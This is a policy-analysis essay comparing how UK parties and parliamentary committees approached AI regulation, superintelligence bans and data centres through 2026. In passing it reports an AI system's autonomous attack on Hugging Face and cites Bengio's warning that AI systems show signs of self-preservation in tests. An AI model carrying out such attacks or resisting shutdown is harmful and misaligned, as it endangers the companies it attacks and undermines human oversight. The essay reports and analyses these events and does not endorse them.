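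He meant the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, amendments would help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and AI-powered attacks, and would cover how to identify, report and review serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers were only "considering" or "exploring" these measures and had offered "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that a duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services, the victims of an attack, and not to the company whose model had caused it.

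On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that AI could become seriously harmful without guardrails. He wanted other countries to agree on them, and asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. 10 Downing Street's subsequent announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, committed the government to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It did not include a promise of a frontier AI bill or a date for a consultation on one.

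## The Conservatives in opposition and Reform UK

The Conservatives attacked Labour's planned AI law in July 2024, before anyone outside government knew what it would contain. Two years later their leader, Kemi Badenoch, was calling AI a danger to national security. Reform UK's pledges on energy and data protection would affect AI companies, and one of its MPs, Danny Kruger, has written an essay on what AI means for Britain. Neither party has had a frontier AI bill to vote on, so the evidence for their views comes from speeches and articles.

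### The attack on Labour's "mystery bill"

Labour's first King's Speech gave no details of the planned AI law, which the Conservatives called a "mystery bill", according to The Stack's *King's Speech*. They said the bill would create months of uncertainty and lose Britain jobs and investment, as they believed had happened in the EU.

The Conservatives were right about the uncertainty, which lasted far longer than a few months. Viscount Camrose was still complaining about it for the party in the Lords in February 2025. But his own government had caused some of it in February 2024, when it set conditions for a law without giving any dates.

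The comparison with Europe was weaker. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks after the King's Speech, and most of its duties applied later, though companies sometimes move investment because they expect a law. The Act also covers many organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, so it is a poor guide to what a short law for a handful of laboratories would cost.

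Complaining about uncertainty also did not commit the Conservatives to a policy, because Labour could have satisfied them either by publishing a bill or by dropping its plan for one.

### Alan Mak and regulation as a last resort

Alan Mak, then the Conservative shadow technology secretary, published *Labour is squandering Britain’s lead on the AI revolution* in the business newspaper City AM in January 2025, the day after Starmer launched Matt Clifford's growth plan. Mak argued that Britain was strong in AI because the Conservatives had backed it early and had declined to copy the EU's AI Act. He called that decision "a Brexit benefit" and said even President Macron had admitted that the EU's approach made it uncompetitive. He urged Labour to keep regulation as "a last resort rather than a first".

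Most of the article was about money. Mak complained that the plan was months late and gave "aspirational dates" instead of the spending commitments he expected. He criticised the cancellation of £1.3 billion of computing projects and the rise in employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, which he said would cost employers £900 more a year. His point about the computing projects was the strongest, since Labour later restored most of the funding for the Edinburgh project.

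Keeping regulation as a last resort makes sense for products whose faults appear gradually and whose makers can correct them. A bank that finds its lending software treats some customers unfairly can withdraw it and compensate them. Waiting to regulate makes much less sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because an attack might be the first proof that Britain needed a law. Sunak had used similar reasoning to justify testing models before release.

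Mak also did not say what would have to go wrong before he would accept regulation, whereas Sunak's ministers had listed their conditions for it. But he was writing for business readers about a plan for growth, so his article is poor evidence of his views on extreme risks.

### Badenoch's "clear and present danger"

Badenoch spoke about those risks on 23 July 2026, three days after Burnham became prime minister and just after OpenAI revealed that its technology was behind the attack on Hugging Face. In LBC's *Badenoch criticises move to close department and put ‘one guy in Cabinet’*, she called the incident "very worrying" and said she wanted a government focused on national security and information security. She said AI was "becoming a clear and present danger" to Britain and the world, a view she attributed to her time as trade secretary, her security briefings and her conversations at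 GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency.

Mak had worried about the effect of taxes and regulation on the AI industry, whereas Badenoch was worried about how AI might affect the country. A Conservative could hold both views in 2026, much as Sunak had thought that humanity might lose control of AI and still opposed an early law.

Badenoch was talking to reporters after a speech about Burnham's first week. In the remarks LBC reported, she asked for more attention from ministers. She neither proposed nor rejected duties on developers or new powers for AISI, so her comments leave open whether the Conservatives would vote for binding rules.

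They do make her party's old reasons for waiting harder to rely on. The first of the 2024 conditions was that existing measures no longer dealt adequately with the risks. A Conservative who agrees with Badenoch about the danger, and who has read about AI agents breaking into a company's systems, could reasonably say that this condition is now met. Another condition was that a law would reduce the danger without unduly harming innovation, and supporters would still have to persuade the party of that.

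### Her criticism of DSIT's closure

Badenoch used the attack on Hugging Face mainly to criticise Burnham's reorganisation of government. She said a prime minister worried about AI would not close the technology department. "He's put one guy in Cabinet to look at AI," she said, arguing that the job would take many more people. She also said she would like to hear Burnham talk about the danger "rather than about the £2 bus fare".

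She had a good case for keeping the department. The Institute for Government judged that DSIT, which Sunak created while Badenoch was in his Cabinet, was a rare reorganisation that ministers had thought through. DSIT had brought related policies together, and Burnham's changes mostly returned them to where they had been before 2023.

Her remark about "one guy" was less fair. Only one Cabinet minister was responsible for AI under Sunak and Starmer too, though that minister was always a secretary of state with a whole department.

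Badenoch also did not mention the new AI Taskforce or the transfer of AI policy to the Cabinet Office, both of which MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) had reported two days earlier. The transfer brings officials closer to the prime minister, which could help when they need a quick decision about a dangerous model. But the Taskforce is devoted mainly to growth, so it only partly answers a complaint about security.

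### Reform UK's plans for data and EU law

In 2026 Robert Jenrick, Reform UK's Treasury spokesman, announced two sets of promises that would affect AI companies, although the party presented them as help for small businesses and a break with Europe.

In the summer he promised to replace the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Britain kept after Brexit. Reform would base the new law on New Zealand's more lenient rules, according to Nation.Cymru's *Reform UK pledges to scrap GDPR for ‘light-touch’ laws*. Jenrick said the existing law had "strangled" technology firms and small businesses. Nigel Farage, the party leader, promoted the wider package as a rescue plan for companies suffering from high taxes and "suffocating EU red tape". It included a tax break for parents and grandparents who invested up to £250,000 in a relative's business, which could help young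 AI companies as well as other small businesses.

GDPR matters to AI because it limits how companies can use personal data, including to train models. It also lets people ask for a human to review important decisions that a computer alone has made about them, such as refusing a loan. A lighter law might save start-ups money but give their customers less protection, depending on which of these rights Reform kept. It would make little difference to the risk of losing control of AI, because GDPR does not limit how powerful a model may become.

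Labour accused Reform of planning to scrap "vital safeguards" and of wanting to "rip up" the Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful material online. Mel Stride, the Conservative shadow chancellor, objected that Reform had given little detail on how it would replace GDPR. His criticism of Jenrick's plan was fair, but it does not show whether the Conservatives would keep GDPR.

Jenrick put GDPR on a longer list in a speech to the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank. Lynch reported in *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws* that a Reform government would repeal 25 laws immediately and review all the others Britain inherited from the EU. The 25 include the habitats directive, which protects wildlife sites and can delay the construction of data centres and other projects.

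Jenrick also argued that if Britain had to lean towards any bloc, it should choose the one with the most innovation, the deepest capital and the lightest regulation. "Today that is America and the English-speaking world," he said. He was speaking about regulation in general, and Lynch does not report any comment from him on AI, but his reasoning implies that a British law on frontier AI much stricter than America's would be a mistake. Following America would not necessarily mean leaving frontier models unchecked, since the Trump administration had set up its own review of powerful new models that June.

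### Danny Kruger's essay

Kruger, the MP for East Wiltshire, defected from the Conservatives to Reform and leads its preparations for government. He ran Jenrick's unsuccessful campaign for the Conservative leadership in 2024, and Jenrick followed him to Reform in January 2026. In *Danny Kruger*, d'Ancona (2026) called him by far the most significant of the five sitting Conservative MPs who had defected by June 2026.

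Gawain Towler, a former head of press for Reform, summarised and praised Kruger's essay on AI. According to Towler, in *The Question the Machine Asks*, Kruger argues that AI is a change in the conditions of national life, comparable to electricity or defence, and more than an industry for the state to support. In his view, a country that controls none of the AI it relies on has lost some of its power to govern itself. Kruger calls this a question of sovereignty, the word he and other Brexit supporters used about Brussels.

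But he does not think Britain can become independent. He expects American dominance to last for "our lifetimes" and accepts that Britain will need American hardware to run American models. He therefore opposes spending large amounts of public money on a British rival to them. Instead he wants Britain to become so useful to the United States that each country depends on the other.

Liz Kendall had made a very similar argument for Labour in April 2026, but she relied on public investment in British AI companies. Kruger's plan relies on data centres, which he says need planning permission and power above all.

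Data centres give a country only limited leverage. An American company unhappy with Britain can build its next one in Norway or Texas, and hosting many American-owned data centres might make Britain more dependent on the United States. The best argument for Kruger's plan is that land with a large electricity supply is scarce, so a country that could offer it quickly would have something to bargain with. A company also cannot easily move a data centre once it has built one.

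### Cheap power and Net Zero

Kruger would supply the electricity from every source that already works, including renewables where they succeed and more gas and nuclear power. Towler says he first thought this was "asserted rather than costed". He changed his mind because Reform opposes Net Zero, the legal target of cutting Britain's greenhouse gas emissions to zero overall by 2050. He blames Net Zero for expensive power, and says Labour cannot have both its data centres and its timetable for clean energy.

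His criticism of Labour has some merit. He cites the defence think tank RUSI, which found that Clifford's plan did not cover energy in enough detail for a country with some of the highest industrial electricity costs in the world.

But Towler's first reaction to Kruger's plan was the better one. Opposing Net Zero makes the plan more consistent but doesn't show what the plan would cost. Clean energy subsidies add to electricity bills, but so does gas, which often sets the wholesale price of power in Britain. A new nuclear station takes a decade or more to build, and cheaper power would not shorten the wait for a grid connection.

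### Human supremacy over machines

Kruger ends his essay with religion. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on Catholic teaching. He signed it exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers during the industrial revolution. The new letter says that a machine has no body, no experience of love or work, and no moral conscience.

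Towler draws from this a principle of "human supremacy", under which machines must serve people, people should refuse any machine that will not, and no amount of economic growth can justify an exception. Towler is so sympathetic to the essay that it is hard to tell how much of this wording is Kruger's own.

The principle would be stricter than anything Sunak or Peter Kyle proposed if a government applied it to frontier AI. Ministers would need to find out whether people could control a system, and would need a legal power to stop it if not. AISI can help only with the first task. Britain would also find it harder to refuse an American system if its economy depended on American AI, as Kruger expects.

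The principle could mean something much milder, such as that a hospital should not let software make the final decision about a patient. Ministers could insist on that without regulating OpenAI or Google.

It is also unclear whether Kruger's AI essay reflects party policy. His job gives his ideas a good chance of influencing a Reform government, but an essay by one MP does not bind his party. In *Can Danny Kruger save Reform?*, the Salisbury Review could not tell whether Reform had endorsed another of his essays, a "doctrine for government" published on his Substack, or whether Kruger was trying to give the party a philosophy it lacked. It is safest to treat the AI essay as his own view unless Farage adopts it.

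### How the two parties compare

The Conservatives and Reform UK have moved close together on energy. The Conservatives fought the 2026 Aberdeen South by-election over North Sea oil and the Net Zero timetable, and won the seat from the SNP by more than 6,000 votes. Towler welcomed this but called it a late conversion. The criticism has some merit, since Parliament passed the 2050 target in 2019 under a Conservative government. In her July speech, Badenoch dismissed the new energy secretary's plans for 2030 as "just slogans". Kruger has gone further in linking energy to AI, treating cheap power as a condition of any influence over the technology.

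Badenoch and Kruger approach national security differently. She was reacting to an AI system that had attacked a company, and wanted ministers to take the danger more seriously. He is more concerned with who holds power over Britain. In a speech on defence in June, he argued that unaccountable officials had too much control of security policy and that elected politicians should take it back, according to The Spectator's *Reform’s ambitious defence offering is worth taking seriously* (2026). The two concerns are compatible, but if Britain aimed only to reduce its dependence on foreign companies, it could succeed and still have no protection against a dangerous model built in London.

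Kruger's distrust of officials could also affect how a Reform government regulates AI. In his "doctrine for government", Kruger wants to return power from unaccountable public bodies to ministers and Parliament. That aim fits poorly with the sector-based regulation the Conservatives chose in 2023, and even less well with the single AI regulator that Lord Holmes has proposed. It would fit better with a law that let AISI examine a model and left the final decision to a minister. Kruger may not have considered any of these options.

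Towler thinks this reveals a deeper difference. He writes that the Conservatives have "only a posture toward regulation" and no belief about what AI is. That describes the white paper reasonably well but is unfair to Sunak, whose October 2023 speech and safety institute both concerned what the technology might do.

Both parties want a smaller state, and both opposed Labour's rise in employers' National Insurance. Mak nevertheless defended a large public investment in computing, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for lower spending. Reform complains that the Conservatives did not cut enough in government. Jenrick said Badenoch had "bottled it" as business secretary, when she abandoned a plan to repeal thousands of EU laws. Supporting any new regulation would be politically risky for her while Reform accuses her of timidity about red tape, even if the regulation covered a technology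 she considers dangerous.

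## The Liberal Democrats and the Greens

In September 2026 Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, called for an international treaty to pause the development of superintelligence. *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* (Alencar, 2026) described this as the strongest criticism of AI by any leading British politician. A month earlier Zack Polanski, who leads the Greens of England and Wales, had called for a freeze on new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

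Both parties think American technology companies have too much power. Davey wants to limit what those companies can build, while Polanski has said more about where they put their data centres and how much water and electricity those centres use.

### Liberal Democrat policy before the treaty

In 2025 the Liberal Democrats treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity that ministers were mishandling. Their *Making Britain a science superpower* (2025) gave the subject one line, promising "sensible regulation of AI" and a national strategy.

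Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, explained the party's thinking that month in a New Statesman article, *We must build public trust in AI* (Collins, 2025). She argued that Britain was good at developing AI but slow to adopt it, and that people would use it more if they trusted it, so safety would help growth. Viscount Camrose had made a similar argument for the Conservatives in 2023 while defending a policy without new laws. The argument works best for products that people can refuse, such as a medical chatbot. It has much less to do with loss of control, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model whether or not the public trusts it.

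Collins criticised Labour for renaming AISI and dropping its work on bias. She suspected the changes were meant to please Elon Musk. She also opposed the government's opt-out plan for copyright, and said it had created "needless conflict" with musicians and writers.

Her third complaint was that Britain had refused to sign what she called an agreement on AI safety at the Paris summit. This overstated what Britain had turned down, which was a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The government said it declined partly because the text dealt too weakly with national security.

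Lord Clement-Jones, who speaks for the party on science in the Lords, has said more about extreme risk. In a debate on 29 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he told peers that the major AI companies were explicitly trying to build superintelligence and that many experts thought it possible within five to ten years. He said nobody had a way to control a system cleverer than people. He remained optimistic about AI's potential but was increasingly alarmed, particularly about its use in defence.

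Clement-Jones also cited Yoshua Bengio's warning that AI systems show "signs of self-preservation". Researchers have mostly seen such behaviour in staged tests. It is good evidence that control may be difficult, but weaker evidence that a system already on sale would resist being switched off.

### What the party voted for in 2026

Liberal Democrat members vote on party policy at their conferences. In autumn 2026 they passed a motion proposed by Collins, with two amendments, as *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. Collins and Clement-Jones had spent about a year running a forum called Everyday AI to develop ideas, according to the Social Liberal Forum's *Getting the Tech Revolution Right* (2026).

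Most of the motion is about growth, skills and Britain's dependence on foreign technology. It asks the government to:

- run "AI sandboxes" for small companies with local councils
- favour British technology in public contracts
- guarantee AI training for adults
- prepare a strategy for computing that builds on British strengths such as chip design
- protect critical public services from total dependence on foreign suppliers.

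On safety, the original text would have widened AISI's scope to include "ethical considerations", so that AI did not entrench existing inequalities. Members voted to replace this with Clement-Jones's proposal that AISI cover frontier systems that pose a material risk to national security, a risk of catastrophe, or a risk of "significant harm to individuals or groups", including through violations of their rights.

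His amendment added extreme risk to the motion and kept civil liberties. AISI already studies national security and catastrophic risks, so the practical change would probably be in civil liberties. Discrimination can violate people's rights, so AISI might again test frontier models for bias. But the amendment would not help someone rejected by a recruitment tool built on an older model, or give AISI any legal powers.

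The motion contains no proposal for a general AI law or a single AI regulator. This is surprising, because one of its complaints is that 71% of British businesses see unclear rules as a barrier to adopting AI. The party had promised a framework for all sectors in its 2024 manifesto, and conference left that promise in place but did not say what the framework should contain. The motion also omits copyright and children's safety online, which have led to much of Parliament's work on technology.

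Members asked for "enforceable multilateral standards" based on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, so supporting its convention does not mean adopting the EU's AI Act.

Britain might also align more closely with the AI Act by joining the EU's single market and customs union. Davey wants to join both, mainly because he expects this to produce enough growth to pay for tax cuts, according to LBC's *Ed Davey vows Lib Dems will ‘fight’ against cynicism and division*. Countries in the single market have to follow most of its rules on products, so Britain would probably have to apply much of the Act, including its duties on developers of the most powerful models. Davey has presented joining as economic policy, but it could give Britain binding rules on frontier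 AI without a British bill.

### Davey's treaty

Davey set out his proposal at the party's conference in Brighton on 22 September 2026. Governments would agree to "press pause" on superintelligence while they created an international system to regulate it. An International AI Safety Agency, based in Britain, would oversee the most powerful systems. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

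He argued that companies were racing one another and nobody could slow them down. "We would never accept that with any other existential threat," he said, as quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *The East End stood firm on Cable Street*. The party argues for a treaty on the grounds that no country can regulate advanced AI effectively alone, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh MP warns AI future cannot be left to ‘cartel’*. A developer or country that stops by itself may lose to a less careful rival, but if everyone stops together, nobody gains an advantage by ignoring the danger.

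Davey also said that the problem was "fundamentally one about power", which was too concentrated and needed breaking up. This fits Liberal Democrat thinking, and it allowed him to attack Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman by name. But concentrated power is a different concern from losing control of AI, and the remedies can conflict. Dividing power among more companies could add competitors to the race he wants to slow down. A treaty binding them all would prevent this, but it would give one international agency a great deal of power.

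Much work remains before an AI agency could operate like the IAEA. IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly diverting nuclear material to make them. They can do this because uranium and plutonium are physical materials they can count. An AI agency would probably have to monitor advanced chips and the large data centres that use them. It would also need a definition of superintelligence that applied before anyone had built it, since a pause after that point would be too late.

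The most immediate obstacle was political. Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that, on the day Davey spoke, Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. A treaty without the United States would leave most frontier developers free to continue. In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, Marr opposed any halt to AI, writing that if politicians ordered the leading Western companies to stop, the technology would "leap ahead in China".

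Marr's objection is much stronger against a Western pause than against the treaty Davey proposed, which would need to include China. It is still a serious problem for Davey, because each country would have to trust that the others had stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear treaties while they were enemies, so rivals can reach agreement. But both governments wanted those treaties, and Trump has made clear that he does not want this one. According to Hughes, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had backed an initiative led by Norway and Finland to draw up global rules. This suggests that Davey could find partners, but not yet the ones he needs most.

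The Liberal Democrats called for a pause and for AI-led growth in the same week. The pause would apply only to superintelligence, so a hospital could go on using AI to read scans. David Chadwick, a Welsh Liberal Democrat MP, said people should be excited about AI's benefits but should not leave decisions about it to a few billionaires in California. The party's distinction is reasonable, but officials would have to decide which work the pause covered, because the same companies often develop current products and more powerful future models from the same research.

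Davey criticised the partnership Burnham had just announced with the United States on AI for defence and critical infrastructure. He said it did not come close to matching the threat and would make Britain more dependent on Trump.

### The Greens' freeze on data centres

Polanski made his proposal on 28 August, when large parts of the country were in drought. He wanted the government to stop approving new data centres in England until it had introduced stricter environmental rules and given communities more say (Eardley and Belli, 2026, *Greens call for temporary ban on new data centres*). Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* (2026) said Britain had more than 500 data centres and developers planned at least 183 more.

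Since 2024 the government has treated data centres as critical infrastructure, like water and energy systems, which makes planning permission easier to get. Polanski wants to reverse this. LBC's *Government must 'slam the brakes' on new data centres* reported that he would allow new centres only if their developers met the highest environmental standards and consulted local people. He also wanted separate criteria for centres vital to national security or public services, and a guarantee that in a drought households, public services and food production would get water before any data centre.

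The national policy is therefore to pause new data centres, then allow some under stricter rules. People campaigning against a single site may only want to keep a particular field or avoid years of construction. Local opposition also crosses party lines. James reports in *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres* that Ian Lavery, the Labour MP for Blyth and Ashington, asked Burnham for a moratorium because he thought other industries would create more jobs on the land.

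An English freeze would also have limited reach. Planning is devolved, and three of Labour's five AI growth zones are in Scotland and Wales.

### Whether the concerns about power and water are justified

The electricity figures support part of Polanski's case. Data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, according to Anderson in *Don't ignore the data!*, and the national energy system operator expects their annual consumption to rise from 5 terawatt hours to 22 by 2030. In Ireland they account for about a fifth of demand. With an increase of that size, Britain's data centres would compete with electric cars and new housing for grid connections, and could raise bills if supply did not keep up.

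LabourList's *AI regulation is key to Labour's climate credibility* (2026) reported a finding by Ofgem, the energy regulator, that proposed AI data centres could need more electricity than the country now uses at its peak. But developers do not build everything they propose, so the figure is a poor forecast of actual demand.

The claim about water is harder to test because Britain has no official figures on how much data centres use. Some cooling systems use far less water than others. A large centre could cause serious difficulty in a dry area even if the national total were small. The lack of data is a good argument for making developers publish their water use, but it does not show that England needs a nationwide freeze.

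The government replied that a pause would cost Britain investment and make it dependent on foreign computers to process sensitive data. A spokesman said it would be "a disaster for jobs and national security". Polanski's separate criteria for essential centres address much of the objection about security, but less of the one about jobs. When he refused Lavery's request, Burnham argued that a data centre can attract other investment over time, though he cited his own experience rather than figures.

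Climate is another difficulty for the Greens. If England rejects a data centre, its owner may build it abroad, where it would still use electricity and might pollute more. A freeze would protect an English village from a data centre's local effects more reliably than it would reduce emissions.

Ministers conceded that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and said developers must plan for clean power and responsible water use. But Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove warned that without urgent action the public would still suffer the environmental and social harm (Hegarty, 2026, *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call*). She said a single very large data centre could need a gigawatt of power, enough for millions of homes.

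The Liberal Democrats took a middle position. Their conference supported more growth zones but wanted data centres to be consistent with net zero by 2050, provide local jobs and use their waste heat. The motion does not mention data centres' water use.

### Green views on companies, workers and superintelligence

Polanski's wider complaint is that Labour has put technology billionaires ahead of the public. In October the Greens accused ministers of being "charmed by corporate lobbyists" after a report found that 84% of ministerial meetings on data centres were with businesses or trade associations (Barber, 2026, *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*). Residents who have to live near a site have a fair complaint if they get much less time with ministers, though ministers planning data centres will naturally meet the companies that build them.

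Polanski has asked for an approach to AI based on public control, environmental responsibility, protection of workers, joined-up planning and democratic accountability. Protection of workers could mean anything from retraining to a legal right to refuse a new system at work, and is less specific than the TUC's demand for collective bargaining.

What the Greens would do about superintelligence is less clear. In his August remarks, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Polanski talked about drought, bills and corporate profit. His principles of public control and accountability would be compatible with strict rules for frontier developers, or even a ban on superintelligence. A freeze on English data centres is a poor substitute for either, because a company can train a dangerous model in Texas and offer it in Britain over the internet.

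### The proposed ban and Burnham's statement

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham supporting a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence in Britain. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that the signatories included Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians. One signatory was the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat peer. The letter also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement, and Davey demanded one eleven days later. Davey's treaty and Sobel's bill have similar aims, but a politician could support the treaty and still think a ban in Britain alone would achieve little.

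The signatures do not commit the SNP to the ban, and the research funding that Plaid Cymru promised in 2024 is not a policy on extreme risk. Scottish and Welsh politicians have more direct influence over data centres, through planning.

In his statement of 30 November, Burnham moved closer to Davey's view of the danger, warning of "a dangerous tipping point" (Self 2026, *Burnham*). He proposed an international compact through the G20 group of large economies, but not the pause or the inspection agency that Davey had demanded. His proposed guardrails covered human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, but not the electricity and water that AI uses, which had been Polanski's main concern. Self's report includes no reaction from Davey or Polanski.

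## Cross-party demands for binding rules, 2023 to summer 2026

MPs and peers were asking for an AI law long before Ed Davey called for a treaty. A Conservative-majority committee of MPs asked for one in August 2023, and Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own AI bill that November. By May 2026, 125 members of the UK's four legislatures had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Some of these politicians feared superintelligence, while others cared more about biased software or Britain's influence abroad.

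### The Commons committee's reports

*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, listed twelve challenges, from bias and privacy to the threat to human life. Greg Clark, a Conservative, chaired the committee until the 2024 election, and its other members were five Conservatives, four Labour MPs and one SNP MP. The committee asked Sunak for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech.

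The committee's main argument was that if Britain waited, EU and US rules could become the world's default even if Britain could have written better ones. In a press release carried by Wired-Gov, it gave GDPR as an example of a standard that was hard to depart from once established. The committee also wanted a bill in the coming session because an election was likely in 2024.

Sunak did not introduce an AI law. Six days after he called the election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The report asked for less than the committee had earlier. It recommended that the next government be "ready to introduce" a law if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient, which was close to what Sunak's ministers had said in February.

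The members were more critical of how the existing system worked. They called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient", and said that reports of AISI struggling to get access to unreleased models were a major concern if accurate. They thought policy should focus on present harms, but that ministers should not ignore existential risk. The Labour government replied in January 2025, more than seven months later.

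### The Lords committee's doubts about extinction

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, took evidence from 41 expert witnesses for its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee complained that Sunak's government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It wanted ministers to do more for British AI companies, settle the copyright dispute, and deal with immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material.

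The committee treated catastrophe and extinction separately. It used "catastrophe" to mean, roughly, more than 1,000 deaths in Britain or over £10 billion of damage. It thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but could not rule one out, and the government's chief scientific adviser confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs. The committee was almost certain that AI would not threaten human existence within three years, and thought it highly unlikely to do so within ten. It called wider fears of extinction "exaggerated".

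Although the peers doubted the extinction argument, they wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models and said it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

The evidence on extinction was more divided than their conclusion. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that these models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, partly because they could not carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with certainty that fixing this would take researchers more than 20 years.

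The committee also cited research suggesting that AI agents could not yet move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made that finding out of date in less than three years. The attack supports the peers' request for compulsory tests and is a reason to be careful with their ten-year forecast, though it does not show that extinction is near.

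### What Lord Holmes proposed

Holmes wanted a law for the whole economy. His bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, would require ministers to set up an AI Authority, which would check that existing regulators were dealing with AI, look for gaps in their powers and keep their approaches consistent. The Authority would also monitor risks, support sandboxes and accredit independent auditors. The bill would put the five principles in Sunak's white paper into law and require the Authority to take them into account.

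Ministers would also have to make regulations that placed duties on businesses:

- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need an AI officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use.
- Anyone training AI would have to give the Authority a record of other people's data and creative work used in the training, and assure it that they had consent.
- Anyone selling an AI product would have to label it clearly and let customers refuse it.
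- Businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems.

The regulations could include fines and criminal offences. Ministers could also abolish the Authority after consulting, if both Houses agreed.

Holmes's bill would do little about loss of control. Developers would not have to give notice of a large training run, and the Authority would have no express power to stop a release. The audit requirement would cover estate agents that use a chatbot as well as frontier laboratories. Holmes said that the AI officer's role need not be a full-time job in a small company, and that all duties should be proportionate. Still, opponents could easily attack a rule that covered every business that "uses" AI.

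### Why a Conservative wanted regulation

Holmes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* opened the bill's main debate in March 2024 by arguing that well-designed rules attract investment. His example was the sandbox for financial technology that Britain started in 2016, which over 50 jurisdictions have copied. In May he added that Britain needed its own law because companies seeking certainty would otherwise follow the EU's AI Act, which he disliked. Alan Mak later praised Britain's lack of such an Act as a benefit of Brexit.

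Holmes was mainly concerned with people whom AI already affects. In *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) described eight of them, including a benefit claimant whose payments stop without explanation and a photographer whose work companies use to train AI. Another is a young woman waiting for a liver transplant, whose place in the queue depends on a score that takes age into account.

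Holmes cites an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. A right to an explanation and an appeal would help people in that position. His case about elections is weaker, because the research he cites found only 16 viral examples of AI misinformation in Britain and no meaningful effect on the result. He also acknowledges early evidence that the liver scheme is reducing deaths on the waiting list, so the patient's complaint is more about fairness and redress than whether the system works.

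### How each government responded to Holmes

Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, replied for Sunak's government that a team inside DSIT could coordinate regulators without a new authority. He said it was too soon to require AI officers even at the developers of the most capable systems, and that nobody had shown that labelling technology would work on a large scale. More broadly, he argued, as Sunak had before Bletchley, that laws passed too early might be ineffective or soon out of date.

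The bill had support from several parties. Another Conservative peer, Fairfax (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, backed it, saying that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had "cried 'fire'" about where the technology was going. The Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches supported its principles. Lord Leong told peers in May that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation", though he did not promise to adopt Holmes's version.

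No peer proposed an amendment, and the bill passed the Lords on 10 May 2024. Sunak called the election twelve days later, before the Commons had debated the bill. The Lords often pass a private member's bill knowing that it will get no further, so this bill's easy passage is only modest evidence of support.

Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025. This time it did not get a second reading. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records no activity after that day. Labour had welcomed the bill's principles in opposition, but in office it left AI to existing regulators, as Camrose had wanted.

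### Holmes's argument of March 2026

Holmes wrote in Computer Weekly that the government, by its own account, needed new Acts of Parliament to deal with four subjects: frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a planned programme of sandboxes. Yet it was offering neither a general AI law nor separate laws on these subjects, he wrote.

He was right to criticise the inaction, but that does not mean Britain needs one law covering all four. Ministers could pass a short Act on each, so that a dispute over copyright would not delay the rest.

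The evidence three regulators had just given to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was a better argument for Holmes's proposed single authority. The regulators said technology was moving faster than regulation and they were short of resources. The equality regulator's budget had been frozen for more than a decade. An AI Authority could share scarce expertise among such bodies, provided ministers funded it.

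### ControlAI and its briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence because of the risk of human extinction. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

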